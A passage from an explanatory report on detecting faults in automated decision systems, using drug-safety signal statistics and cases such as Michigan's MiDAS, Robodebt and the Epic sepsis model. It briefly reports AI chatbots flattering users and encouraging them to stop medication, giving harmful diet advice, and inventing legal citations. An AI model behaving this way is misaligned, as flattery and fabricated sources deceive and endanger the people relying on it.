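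A single product can also hide a fault in another, an effect called masking. Suppose the example also included a notorious System C with 1,000 reports, 900 of them alleging wrongful denial. Of the 5,000 reports about systems other than A, 1,000 would then allege wrongful denial, or 20%. System A's PRR would fall to 0.6 and its signal would disappear, although System A had not changed. Masking is easier to deal with than a shared fault, because the analyst can leave System C out and recalculate the ratio.

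### How soon the statistics pick up a drug reaction

Hashiguchi and colleagues tested how long disproportionality analysis takes to produce a signal. They chose six drug-reaction pairs and calculated the PRR, ROR and IC for every quarter after the drug's US launch, using FDA reports from 2002 to 2009. Three of the reactions were already on the label at launch. The other three were unknown then, and the FDA later issued a warning about each.

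| Drug and reaction | On the label at launch? | First signal, months after launch | First signal if reports had arrived after 15 days | First FDA advisory, months after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin, muscle breakdown | Yes | 5–10 | Up to 1 | – |
| Aripiprazole, neuroleptic malignant syndrome | Yes | 2–7 | 2–4 | – |
| Teriparatide, high blood calcium | Yes | 5–9 | 2–7 | – |
| Telithromycin, severe liver injury | No | 18–23 | 9–11 | 21 |
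| Varenicline, suicidal behaviour | No | 19–24 | 7–12 | 20 |
| Exenatide, pancreatitis | No | 33–44 | 0–5 | 30 |

Across all three measures, signals for known reactions took 2 to 10 months and signals for unknown ones took 18 to 44. (The paper's abstract gives 19 to 44, but its table starts at 18.) For every pair, the ROR crossed its threshold first or tied for first. It may just be more sensitive, and a more sensitive measure usually gives more false alarms.

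Part of the difference between known and unknown reactions comes from how long people took to report. For known reactions, the median time from the start of the reaction to the FDA's receipt of a report was between 99 and 125.5 days, depending on the drug. For unknown reactions it was between 173 and 327.5 days before the FDA's warning. A doctor who doesn't suspect the drug has no reason to report it. After the warnings the medians fell sharply:

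| Drug | Median days from reaction to report, before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin | 327.5 | 16 |
| Varenicline | 173 | 57 |
| Exenatide | 238 | 87 |

The warnings very likely sped up reporting, though perhaps not by this much. A reaction that began late in the study could enter the data only if someone reported it quickly, which is the right truncation described earlier. The telithromycin figures also rest on just 28 reports in total.

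The statistics did less well when compared with the FDA's own warnings. Three measures applied to three unknown reactions gave nine signals. Only one, the ROR for telithromycin, came in an earlier quarter than the FDA's first advisory. Four came in the same quarter and four later. Someone at the FDA or in a clinic had usually noticed the problem before a quarterly screen would have. For telithromycin, a journal published three case reports on 20 January 2006, the month of the advisory.

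This doesn't settle whether statistical screening is slower than careful reading of cases. Hashiguchi and colleagues picked the six pairs arbitrarily, and all had received wide media coverage. The FDA had already confirmed and warned about the three unknown reactions, so the study could not include a reaction that statistics would have found and human reviewers missed. It also left out slow harms such as cancer, which doctors are least likely to link to a drug on their own. On the other hand, Hashiguchi and colleagues cite a 2007 report by the Japanese drug regulator in which the measures missed more than half of what they should have found. In FDA data, the ROR had a sensitivity of 47.6%, the PRR 35.2% and the IC 34.3%.

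Hashiguchi and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if every late report had reached the FDA 15 days after the reaction began. Seventeen of the 18 signals would have come earlier. The signals for telithromycin and varenicline would have come 7 to 14 months sooner and those for exenatide 31 to 41 months sooner, so all nine signals for unknown reactions would have preceded the FDA's warning.

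The simulation overstates how much faster reporting would help. Of the 123 reports on varenicline and suicidal behaviour, 121 arrived in or after the quarter of the FDA's first advisory, and many of the people who sent them had presumably read it. The simulation moves their reports to before the advisory, but without that warning some of them would never have reported. The 15-day limit comes from a US rule that a company must pass on a serious, unexpected reaction within 15 days of hearing about it. If a doctor takes eight months to suspect the drug, the report will be eight months late even if the company obeys the rule.

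### Harms nobody reports, and harms everybody reports

Most of the delay in a reporting system may therefore come before anyone files a report. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (2024) lists the usual reasons why harms from medical devices go unreported: people do not realise that the device was involved, do not know how to report it, or work somewhere with a general habit of not reporting. Manufacturers' legal duty to report does not guarantee a complete record. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, describes research that found at least 12,000 adverse events missing from the FDA's count because the agency had let some companies submit "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information.

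Under-reporting does not change the ratios if it affects every system and every kind of complaint equally, because all four cells of the table shrink by the same proportion. If people filed only a quarter as many reports, System A would have 3 wrongful denials among 25 reports, the others would have 25 among 1,000, and the PRR would still be 4.8. Chi-squared would fall from 33 to about 8, which still counts as a signal.

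What suffers is the time it takes to get there. Because the usual thresholds require three reports, the average wait for a signal is at least

3 ÷ (harms per month × share reported)

If a fault causes 50 wrongful denials a month and one victim in ten reports it, the third report comes after about 18 days. If one in a hundred does, it comes after six months. Any delay between each harm and its report adds to these times. If nobody reports the fault, complaints will never reveal it. In the OxRec case, probation officers could not see that a score was wrong, so even an excellent complaints database would have contained nothing about the swapped formulas.

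Uneven reporting is harder to deal with because it does change the ratios. People who receive a benefit by mistake have no reason to complain, unlike people who lose one, so a database of complaints will undercount wrongful approvals. Publicity inflates the count of the errors it covers. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about wrongful denials by System A, and 30 more people report one. System A now has 42 wrongful denials among 130 reports, and its PRR rises from 4.8 to 12.9, though its error rate has not changed.

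Drug regulators call this stimulated reporting, and the data from Hashiguchi and colleagues seem to contain a good deal of it. In their data, 22 of the 28 telithromycin reports and 284 of the 328 exenatide reports arrived in or after the quarter of the FDA's advisory. Their paper also describes an earlier case in which reports of high blood potassium with the heart drug spironolactone rose markedly after a study drew attention to the risk. The risk was real and had become better known, but anyone who treated the rising ratio as independent confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice. The effect may not be general, because a 2014 study cited in the paper found that FDA alerts had little influence on most reporting, with exceptions for certain drugs.

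AI complaints may depend more on publicity, since many appear on social media instead of in an official database. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, which proposes public reporting systems for AI, describes how users responded after OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025. They posted examples of the chatbot flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging them to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week, far faster than any drug signal in the table above. The paper argues that this was partly luck, because the fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Reddit posts about people who developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation did not lead to a comparable response, perhaps because the problem was harder to fix, and perhaps because a long personal story spreads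 less easily and looks less like evidence of a general fault.

Counting AI incidents over time has the same weakness. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that a rising count can mean that people report more readily, that they use AI more, or that each use has become more dangerous. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that an apparent rise may reflect a spike in media attention. Disproportionality analysis partly corrects for growth in use, because it compares one share of reports with another, but not for a burst of publicity about one fault in one product.

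### Whether AI reports can bear the method

No published study appears to have calculated a PRR, ROR or IC for reports about AI or other software. The obvious place to try is MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device problems. Manufacturers, importers and health facilities must report deaths and serious injuries there, and manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again.

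Very few reports in the database are about software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019, of which 215 carried a product code for software that is a medical device in its own right. These codes don't cover software built into a scanner or a pump. Ren and colleagues used later data that included such combined products, and could match only 52 of 903 AI devices to any MAUDE report.

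Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examine these reports most closely, in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. They searched for reports about 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found 943. Two products account for 63% of them. One is a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, with 319 reports, most of them about wrong identifications. The other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, with 275. If an analyst screened these reports for problems with any other device, they would be comparing it mainly with these two products.

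Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own breakdown by product type doesn't fit the 98% figure, since the four types with the most reports account for 776, or 82%. The reports are heavily concentrated either way, but Babic and colleagues caution that the products with the most reports aren't necessarily bad. Their manufacturers may just be more conscientious about reporting.

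At the other end of the list, seven of the 20 product types have fewer than three reports, too few to reach the usual minimum for a signal. One of the seven is a platform that lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely. Both of its reports describe emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people. A statistical screen would not flag them, but a person reading them would want to know more. With so few reports, reading them is probably still the better method.

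The date of the event is also missing from 32% of these reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, so nobody can calculate the time between the harm and the report in those cases. The reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13% for devices in general, and the location of the event is missing from all of these reports.

The information in the reports can be misleading. The FDA sorts events into deaths, injuries and malfunctions, and 91% of the AI reports are malfunctions. Even a product with nothing but malfunctions would have only 1.1 times the average share, so a PRR for malfunctions could hardly exceed 1.1. MAUDE has finer problem codes that would work better, but someone still has to choose the right one. Both deaths in the data came with a statement that the device was not responsible. One injury involved a heart scan analysis that wrongly cleared a patient,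 who later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software. Some of the glucose meter's "malfunctions" were user errors, such as using expired test strips.

Better forms would fix some of this, but some AI faults do not show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Something is clearly wrong only if the device gives 80% to a hundred patients and just 30 of them have the disease. A gradual loss of accuracy as patients change also causes no identifiable event, and the FDA's system has no way to report it. Nobody has a reason to file a report, either, when doctors find a tool useless and quietly stop looking at it.

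The databases themselves make the search harder. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed a sample of 20 databases from around the world. Most of them do not mark which devices use AI, and the same product can have different names in different countries. The reviewers also doubted whether everything on the FDA's list of AI devices belonged there. They tried to automate the search for reports of harm with language-processing software, but it was too inaccurate, so they had to do much of the screening by hand.

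The closest thing to a working method for AI complaints comes from *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), which compares groups of people affected by one system instead of comparing one system with others. If a group makes up 10% of loan applicants but 20% of those who complained about the decision, it accounts for twice the expected share of complaints. The database's administrator has to know who the applicants were, as a bank or benefits agency generally does.

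Some groups may complain more readily than others, and the method allows for that. If a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of the population, and each harm in that group leads to at most *b* times as many reports as average, then

risk of harm in the group ÷ average risk ≥ β/*b*

With β at 1.75 and *b* at 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. But *b* has to come from another source, because the reports alone are not enough to determine it.

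Dai and colleagues tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They replayed the 2021 reports in the order they arrived and checked 29 groups defined by age and sex. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and the size of the excess it was set to detect. The earliest alarm would have come on 22 February and the latest on 20 April. Alarms for boys aged 12 to 17 would have come in May or early June, soon after the US authorised the vaccine for children aged 12 to 15.

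These results are impressive, though Dai and colleagues had the advantage of searching only for myocarditis. They reasonably assumed that doctors' case reports in early 2021 would have led an administrator to look for it. They also had to estimate how many young men had received the vaccine, by multiplying the overall share of men by the overall share of young adults. In a second test, which used mortgage decisions and assumed patterns of reporting, the method identified groups already known to face discrimination.

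Comparing groups within one AI system can reveal a fault that comparing systems would miss. If every lender used the same faulty model and it hurt one group most, a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) comparing lenders would be 1, but that group would still be over-represented in the complaints about each lender. Neither comparison would detect a shared fault that hurt everyone equally.

### What an AI error report should contain

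Drug reports are useful in bulk because they record the same things in the same way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that analysis across many AI incidents also needs shared categories and a shared reporting system, and describes the field as still at an early stage. The reporting problems above suggest a fairly short list of what to record.

| What to record | What it allows |
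|---|---|
| The system, its version and the organisation using it | Grouping reports about one product and spotting a jump after an update |
| The underlying model, if another company supplied it | Finding a fault that several products share |
| The type of decision | Comparing benefit denials with other benefit denials |
| The harm, chosen from a fixed list, with a description in the reporter's own words | Counting reports while leaving room for faults that nobody put on the list |
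| The dates of the decision, of the moment someone noticed the error and of the report | Measuring each part of the delay |
| The input and output, or a transcript | Reproducing the error |
| What the human user did with the result | Separating faults in the system from mistakes in using it |
| The reporter's role and basic facts about the person affected | Judging the report and comparing groups |

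Version numbers matter more for AI than for most drugs, because a supplier can change a system overnight. Ong and colleagues recommend standard identifiers that software can read, so that analysts can follow a device across versions and countries. Babic and colleagues also propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to a device's training data or the conditions of its use. Analysts can interpret a complaint much more easily if they know it arrived just after such a change.

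People affected by a decision often won't be able to fill in most of this form. Someone who has lost a benefit may not know that software was involved, let alone which version. The organisation that made the decision would have to supply those details automatically, for example through a reference number on the decision letter. It could also publish how many decisions each version had made, so that analysts could calculate complaint rates instead of relying on ratios between reports.

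The effect of a report also depends on who receives it. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, a company that collects reports about its own system knows most about it and can fix it directly, but can also choose to ignore what it learns. An outside body such as a regulator or charity can apply pressure but sees little beyond the reports. A hospital that buys an AI product is in between, because it cannot rewrite the software but can warn its own staff and press the supplier. One hospital system, for example, gathered clinicians' written comments on an AI tool that drafts medical notes, along with their corrections to its drafts.

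Even a well-run complaints system can miss a widespread fault if it handles each complaint separately. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints on to the bank concerned, which must respond, but a fault that affects thousands of other customers can continue. Academic researchers have found troubling patterns by analysing these complaints together, but *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* reports no known enforcement action or new law that resulted from these patterns.

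## Case histories from benefits agencies, courts and hospitals

After an automated system has harmed thousands of people, judges, auditors and commissions of inquiry often question the staff and read their emails. They can then date events that a complaints database leaves out, such as the first time an employee warned a manager. In the best-documented benefits cases, people objected early and the agencies carried on, so most of the delay came after the first warning. But with two models that ranked people for attention, one in a Dutch city and one in American hospitals, hardly anyone affected knew there was anything to object to, and the faults came out only when someone examined the models.

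A dash in the table marks a step with no clear date.

| System | Type | Start | First complaint | First internal warning | Public exposure | Official admission | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment fraud system | Fixed rules | October 2013 | Soon after the start | Undated, perhaps before the start | April 2015 | December 2016 | August 2015 |
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed rules | July 2015 | 2016 | November 2014 | Late 2016 | November 2019 | November 2019 |
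| Arkansas home-care allocation | Fixed rules | January 2016 | 2016 | – | 2016 | During the lawsuits | About three years after the start |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Machine learning to select cases, staff and fixed rules to decide them | 2013 | 2014 | March 2017 | August 2017 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Rotterdam welfare risk model | Machine learning | 2017 | – | – | 2021 | – | 2021 |
| Epic sepsis model, US hospitals | Statistical model fitted to patient data | 2017 | – | – | June 2021 | – | Replaced from 2022 |

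### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. The software compared claimants' statements with their employers' reports and sent a questionnaire to any claimant whose account didn't match. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, it recorded deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The penalty was two to four times the disputed benefit. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it followed "logic trees" that the agency had supplied.

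Another rule spread a person's earnings evenly over time. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes the case of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job in February. The agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 a week, even in the weeks when he was out of work and claiming benefits.

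Lawyers across the state were soon getting calls from baffled claimants. In 2014 the agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average, according to the broadcaster Michigan Public (2015). That total alone should have led the agency to ask whether fraud had grown so much in a year.

Individual claimants had much more trouble getting anyone's attention. The first notice went to an online account that most people checked only while they were receiving benefits. They then had 30 days to appeal. In one month of 2014, claimants made more than 260,000 calls during business hours, and the agency didn't answer about 90% of them. It had also laid off hundreds of employees who used to investigate fraud claims.

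Lawyers at the Sugar Law Center, a legal charity in Detroit, helped hundreds of accused people and gradually worked out which rules had produced the charges. They did by hand what a good complaints system should do. The centre sued the agency in April 2015, as Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015) reported.

The agency received at least one internal warning, but its date is uncertain. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency, testified that he advised against the fraud logic trees and that his advice went "unheeded". In a later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan could not establish whether he had told Sharon Moffet-Massey, director from April 2014, her predecessor, or both. Moffet-Massey testified that she knew of no real problems. Around August 2015 she had the automatic fraud decisions turned off because staff had told her that the system was finding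 fraud too often.

The detection lag was therefore about 22 months if that alert counts as detection, and possibly zero if Geskey's advice does. Either way, claimants were complaining for most of the time the system ran.

The agency stopped the automatic decisions well before it admitted how bad they had been. In September 2015 Moffet-Massey was still arguing with the US Department of Labor about whether federal rules allowed them, and in November the department formally found that they did not. The state's auditor general then reported that only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal, according to Michigan Public (2016). The figure that made the case famous came out in December 2016. The state had re-examined part of the 53,633 automated cases and found the system wrong in 93% of those it checked, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced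 state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) counts 20,965 wrong findings among 22,427 reviewed.

The 93% applies only to the cases the state had reviewed by then, and the error rate may have been different in the rest. By August 2017 the agency had finished reviewing a wider group of 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people. It reversed 85% of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), although Undark puts the share at about two-thirds.

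Undark also reports that 44% of fraud findings were wrong in cases where a person had some part in the review, so human involvement didn't make the process safe. Staff could decide cases using the same logic trees as the software, and a reviewer who did so would have repeated the fault.

Undoing the harm took much longer than switching off the software. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency accused Grant Bauserman on 3 December 2014, and he protested in time. The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It voided the accusation on 30 September 2015, three weeks after he had filed a class action. Carmelita Colvin, whom the agency also accused in 2014, waited longer. A sheriff's office turned her down for a job in 2017 because of the charge and the debt, and a judge did not dismiss her case until early 2020. The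 state's supreme court ruled only in 2022 that victims could sue for damages.

### Robodebt

In July 2015, a month before Michigan turned off its automatic fraud decisions, Australia introduced Robodebt, a scheme with much the same arithmetic error. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it equally among the 26 fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If that person had claimed benefits in the second half, the scheme would calculate an overpayment, which they then had to disprove.

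Officials knew about the flaw before the scheme began. In November 2014, David Mason of the Department of Social Services wrote that the averaging method did not comply with the law, which required the department to assess income fortnight by fortnight. In January 2015, a colleague advised that using the income data in this way would need new legislation. Both warnings appear in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

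The cabinet committee that approved the scheme in March 2015 did not see this advice. A royal commission found that the submission to the committee left out the averaging and the legal obstacle. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments were preparing the submission.

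The scheme ran until November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. If Mason counts as someone able to act, the error was recognised eight months before launch, and all 52 months were correction lag. If only ministers or heads of department count, some of that time was detection lag. Either way, statistical monitoring would have added little, because the people running the scheme already had access to the objection that eventually ended it.

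According to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, compliance officers gave further warnings verbally and in writing in early 2016, and managers dismissed them. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by the end of that year. Newspapers were by then carrying many stories about people who did not owe the money. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, asked the government to suspend the scheme. The department paused it in January 2017 to fix some practical problems and then resumed it.

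The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was one of two outside checks that could have ended Robodebt in 2017, but concluded in April that the scheme was consistent with the law. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. According to the royal commission, officials handed over the 2014 legal advice with a false explanation that the scheme had changed since then, and withheld the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have shown that this was false. The Ombudsman's inquiry probably made matters worse, because the government could then cite an independent finding in its favour.

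The second check was the tribunal that hears appeals about benefits. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, ruled in March 2017 that the averaging was unlawful, and again four more times that year. But he sat in the tribunal's first tier, where hearings are private and decisions are not published, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Other people with the same kind of debt could not use his reasoning, and the department could comply with each ruling without changing the scheme.

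Most of the damage came after these warnings. The Australian Government's response to the royal commission says most people were targeted after early 2017, and cites evidence of 681,292 reviews from then on. Madeleine Masterton challenged a A$40,000 debt in the Federal Court in 2019. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that a government lawyer advised in March that year that the scheme was probably unlawful, and that the department dropped her debt, which avoided a ruling on the method. The scheme continued until the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave similar advice in September. In a November 2020 settlement, the government agreed to repay A$751 million and pay A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*.

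### Arkansas and the Dutch childcare affair

In 2016, Arkansas stopped relying on nurses' judgement to set disabled people's hours of home care and began using an algorithm called RUGS, which sorted people into care categories by fixed rules. Many lost hours of help they needed to get out of bed or eat. They noticed the effect immediately, but no state official could explain the cut, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), which also describes one person who wrote to the state asking it to go back to human assessment.

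Legal aid lawyers sued, and it emerged only during the litigation that the software had not accounted properly for cerebral palsy, so some people with the condition got too few hours. A state court invalidated the system on separate grounds, because it had been adopted in breach of the rules for new agency policies. A lawsuit over procedure can therefore stop a faulty system before anyone has fully explained the fault. About three years still passed between the system's launch and its abandonment, nearly all of that time after the first complaints. The state later paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others with similar cuts received nothing.

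The Dutch childcare affair is harder to classify, because machine learning was only one part of it. From 2013 the tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a model that learned from past cases which applications staff should check. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. Staff then applied a very strict reading of the law, under which a parent who made a small mistake might have to repay a whole year's benefit. A better model would have selected different families, who would have faced the same repayment demands.

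In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, spent years pressing for documents. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her managers set this aside. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority publicly that August. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws pursued the story from 2018, ministers admitted serious wrongs in 2019, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Most of the delay came after the first complaint, which was made at most a year or so after the benefits were stopped.

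Johnson and colleagues seem to merge the childcare affair with another Dutch case. In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a separate fraud-detection system that linked personal data from several government bodies, because it violated the right to privacy. The €30,000 payments they mention went to victims of the childcare affair.

### Faults that gave nobody a reason to complain

In 2017 Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model to rank welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules. Investigators called in people with high scores, who generally did not know that a model had picked them or which of its 315 inputs had raised their score. In 2021 the city's audit office warned that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* later obtained and tested the model, and in 2023 they published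 evidence that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score.

Roughly four years passed before the public warning and less than one year after it, whereas in Michigan and Australia the longer delay came after the warning. An auditor with access to the system found the problem, as the inspectors did with OxRec. The dispute was partly about policy, as was the one over OxRec's use of neighbourhood and income.

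Errors in the Epic sepsis model were even harder to detect through complaints. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to much of the US hospital system, released the model in 2017 to warn clinicians about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Several hundred hospitals used it. When the model failed to warn about a patient, clinicians saw no alert, just as with healthy patients. They could see false alarms, but any single one could seem like reasonable caution.

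In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a comparison of the model's scores with patient outcomes at their hospital. The model scored 0.63 on the scale used earlier for OxRec, where 0.5 is chance, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it introduced a new version. According to Johnson and colleagues, the new version used different inputs, predicted a different outcome and came with advice that each hospital train it on its own patients.

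Detection took about four years, and the first correction took a little over one. In principle, hospitals had the necessary records much earlier, but it took researchers with the time and skill to match thousands of alerts to diagnoses. No patient or nurse could have made that comparison from a single case.

### What larger collections of cases add

Johnson and colleagues built timelines for 40 algorithms that critics had wanted to end, 16 of which were the targets of campaigns outside the United States. The algorithms include benefits systems, chatbots, facial recognition and hiring software, and are a mix of machine learning and hand-written rules. By the time of the study, the organisations responsible had abandoned 24 of the 40, and had chosen to abandon more than half of those 24.

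When a court or regulator forced an institution to stop using a system, the process often took several years, much longer than when the institution stopped voluntarily. It was also expensive. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement over an algorithm that set care budgets. Litigation itself may not cause the delay, because people usually sue after an agency has refused to change, and so the cases that reach court are the ones where agencies resist most.

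Publicity sometimes led to a much faster response. For four years, Oregon's Department of Human Services had been piloting a tool to screen child-abuse reports. It decided to stop using the tool about two weeks after an Associated Press investigation of a similar one. The National Eating Disorders Association took its chatbot Tessa offline two days after an activist posted screenshots of it giving harmful diet advice. Tessa had been available for 15 months by then, and it is not clear when the bad advice began, so the problem may have persisted for a long time before the screenshots appeared.

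Johnson and colleagues also found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on other people. Chatbot users know they are talking to software and can save what it wrote, whereas people scored by a police force or welfare office may not know the algorithm exists. In Pittsburgh, the public learned from an academic paper about a predictive policing trial that had begun some 20 months earlier.

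Missouri published its proposed home-care algorithm before using it. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, and found that many people would lose care and that the rules contained logical errors. This is the only case here in which outsiders found the fault before it could cause a wrong decision. They used the published formula and realistic test data, and needed no new monitoring technology.

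Most of the organisations that abandoned their systems did not revisit earlier decisions, such as rejections of job applicants. The main exception was Britain's 2020 school grades, which exam boards withdrew and replaced about a week after students protested against an algorithm's results. Every student had received their grade on the same day and could compare it with their teacher's prediction, so the pattern quickly became obvious.

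Gules-Guctas (2025), in *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, analysed 71 federal and state court dockets about disability, unemployment and food benefits in the United States. The systems departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or the inherent limits of software distorted how legal rules were translated into code. Gules-Guctas concludes that these are problems of administration as much as technology, which fits both Michigan and Robodebt, where the software did what officials had asked.

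*Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023) helps explain why such errors take so long to reach a court. Claimants got no useful explanation of the decision and did not understand how the system worked, and the usual appeal hearings were poorly suited to questioning it. Many first noticed something was wrong because the result clashed with years of earlier decisions about them, a history that new claimants lack. Exposing a fault then depended on claimants' persistence and on whether they had a legal right to challenge the procedure. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), a review of about ten years of lawsuits, likewise attributes the problems to agencies that adopted these tools without effective notice or oversight.

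Neither collection can provide a typical lag. Johnson and colleagues compared their cases qualitatively and chose them partly because there was enough public information to build a timeline, while a docket exists only if somebody sued. Faults that staff noticed and fixed in a week rarely reach a newspaper or a judge, so notorious cases may make the usual delay look too long. Faults that nobody has found yet are also missing, which makes the delay look too short. An average of the six systems in the table would be even less reliable, because they became famous in large part for their size and duration.

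### Invented citations and the people who check them

Generative AI has introduced an error that is unusually easy to verify, because the reader only has to look up the source. When a lawyer or official asks a chatbot for help with a document, the chatbot can invent a quotation or cite a judgment or article that does not exist. The table gives the time from filing or publication until someone raised the problem with the court or in public. The first case is older and is included for comparison.

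| Document | Date | Who raised the problem | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, New York | 1 March 2023 | Opposing lawyers | 14 days |
| Motion in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Wyoming | 22 January 2025 | Opposing lawyers and the judge | At most 15 days |
| Brief in *Coomer v. Lindell*, Colorado | 25 February 2025 | The judge | 55 days |
| US government report on children's health ("MAHA report") | 22 May 2025 | Journalists at NOTUS | 7 days |
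| Workforce plan by Deloitte for Newfoundland's health service | May 2025 | Journalists at *The Independent* | About 6 months |
| Judge's ruling in a lawsuit against CorMedix, New Jersey | 30 June 2025 | Lawyers for the losing side | 22 days |
| Deloitte review for Australia's employment department | July 2025 | An academic | Under 2 months |
| Newfoundland's plan for its education system | 28 August 2025 | Journalists at CBC | 15 days |

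Not every author admitted using AI. The White House blamed errors in the children's health report on formatting, and the source of the false references in Newfoundland's education plan remains disputed. In the New Jersey case, the judge later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT. The Australian review, which examined software that penalises jobseekers, included an invented quotation from the court case that ended Robodebt.

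These delays lasted days or months, compared with years for the benefits systems. One explanation is that a lawsuit involves an opponent who gains from finding mistakes. The New York and Wyoming cases fit this explanation well. Opposing lawyers had to read the filings closely to answer them, and exposing a fake citation helped their side. Court deadlines probably shortened the delays too, since lawyers often have only a week or two to respond.

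But the Colorado brief also had an opponent, and it was the judge who confronted its authors with a list of almost 30 defective citations, at a hearing nearly eight weeks later. Journalists exposed the errors in the children's health report in a week and those in the education plan in about two, though they were not party to any dispute. Both documents were politically sensitive, so many people had a motive to check them. The health workforce plan attracted less attention, and its false references lasted about six months. Motivation seems to matter, but it need not come from a formal adversary. It also helps greatly that false citations appear in the document itself, where any reader can check them.

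The benefits cases help test this explanation because they also had motivated opponents. Michigan's claimants found lawyers within months, but those lawyers could see the accusation and not the rule behind it, so they had to infer the rule from many clients. With OxRec, a defence lawyer had even less to go on because the wrong scores looked normal. An opponent shortens detection mainly when the document they receive contains evidence of the error.

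The comparison is limited because the table contains only false citations that someone found, and a brief filed against a person with no lawyer may get less scrutiny. A fairer test would check every citation in a random sample of filings, both contested and uncontested.

Opponents also have more power in a courtroom than in a dispute with a benefits agency. When an opponent finds a fake case, the judge can order the lawyer who cited it to explain within days, so the error quickly reaches someone able to act on it. Masterton was also a motivated opponent, and she was right about Robodebt, but the department ended her part in the case by cancelling her debt and kept using the method on everyone else.

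## AI incident databases and engineering logs

Inquiries and lawsuits document a few scandals in detail. To study AI failures in larger numbers, researchers use public incident databases, compiled mostly from press reports, and the records of engineers who run AI systems. The databases suggest delays of days to months, and the engineers' records suggest hours to weeks. Neither range is directly comparable with OxRec's seven years, because the databases mainly show how long the press took to report a harm, and many of the faults engineers recorded were in systems whose output somebody was reading every day.

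### How the databases collect cases

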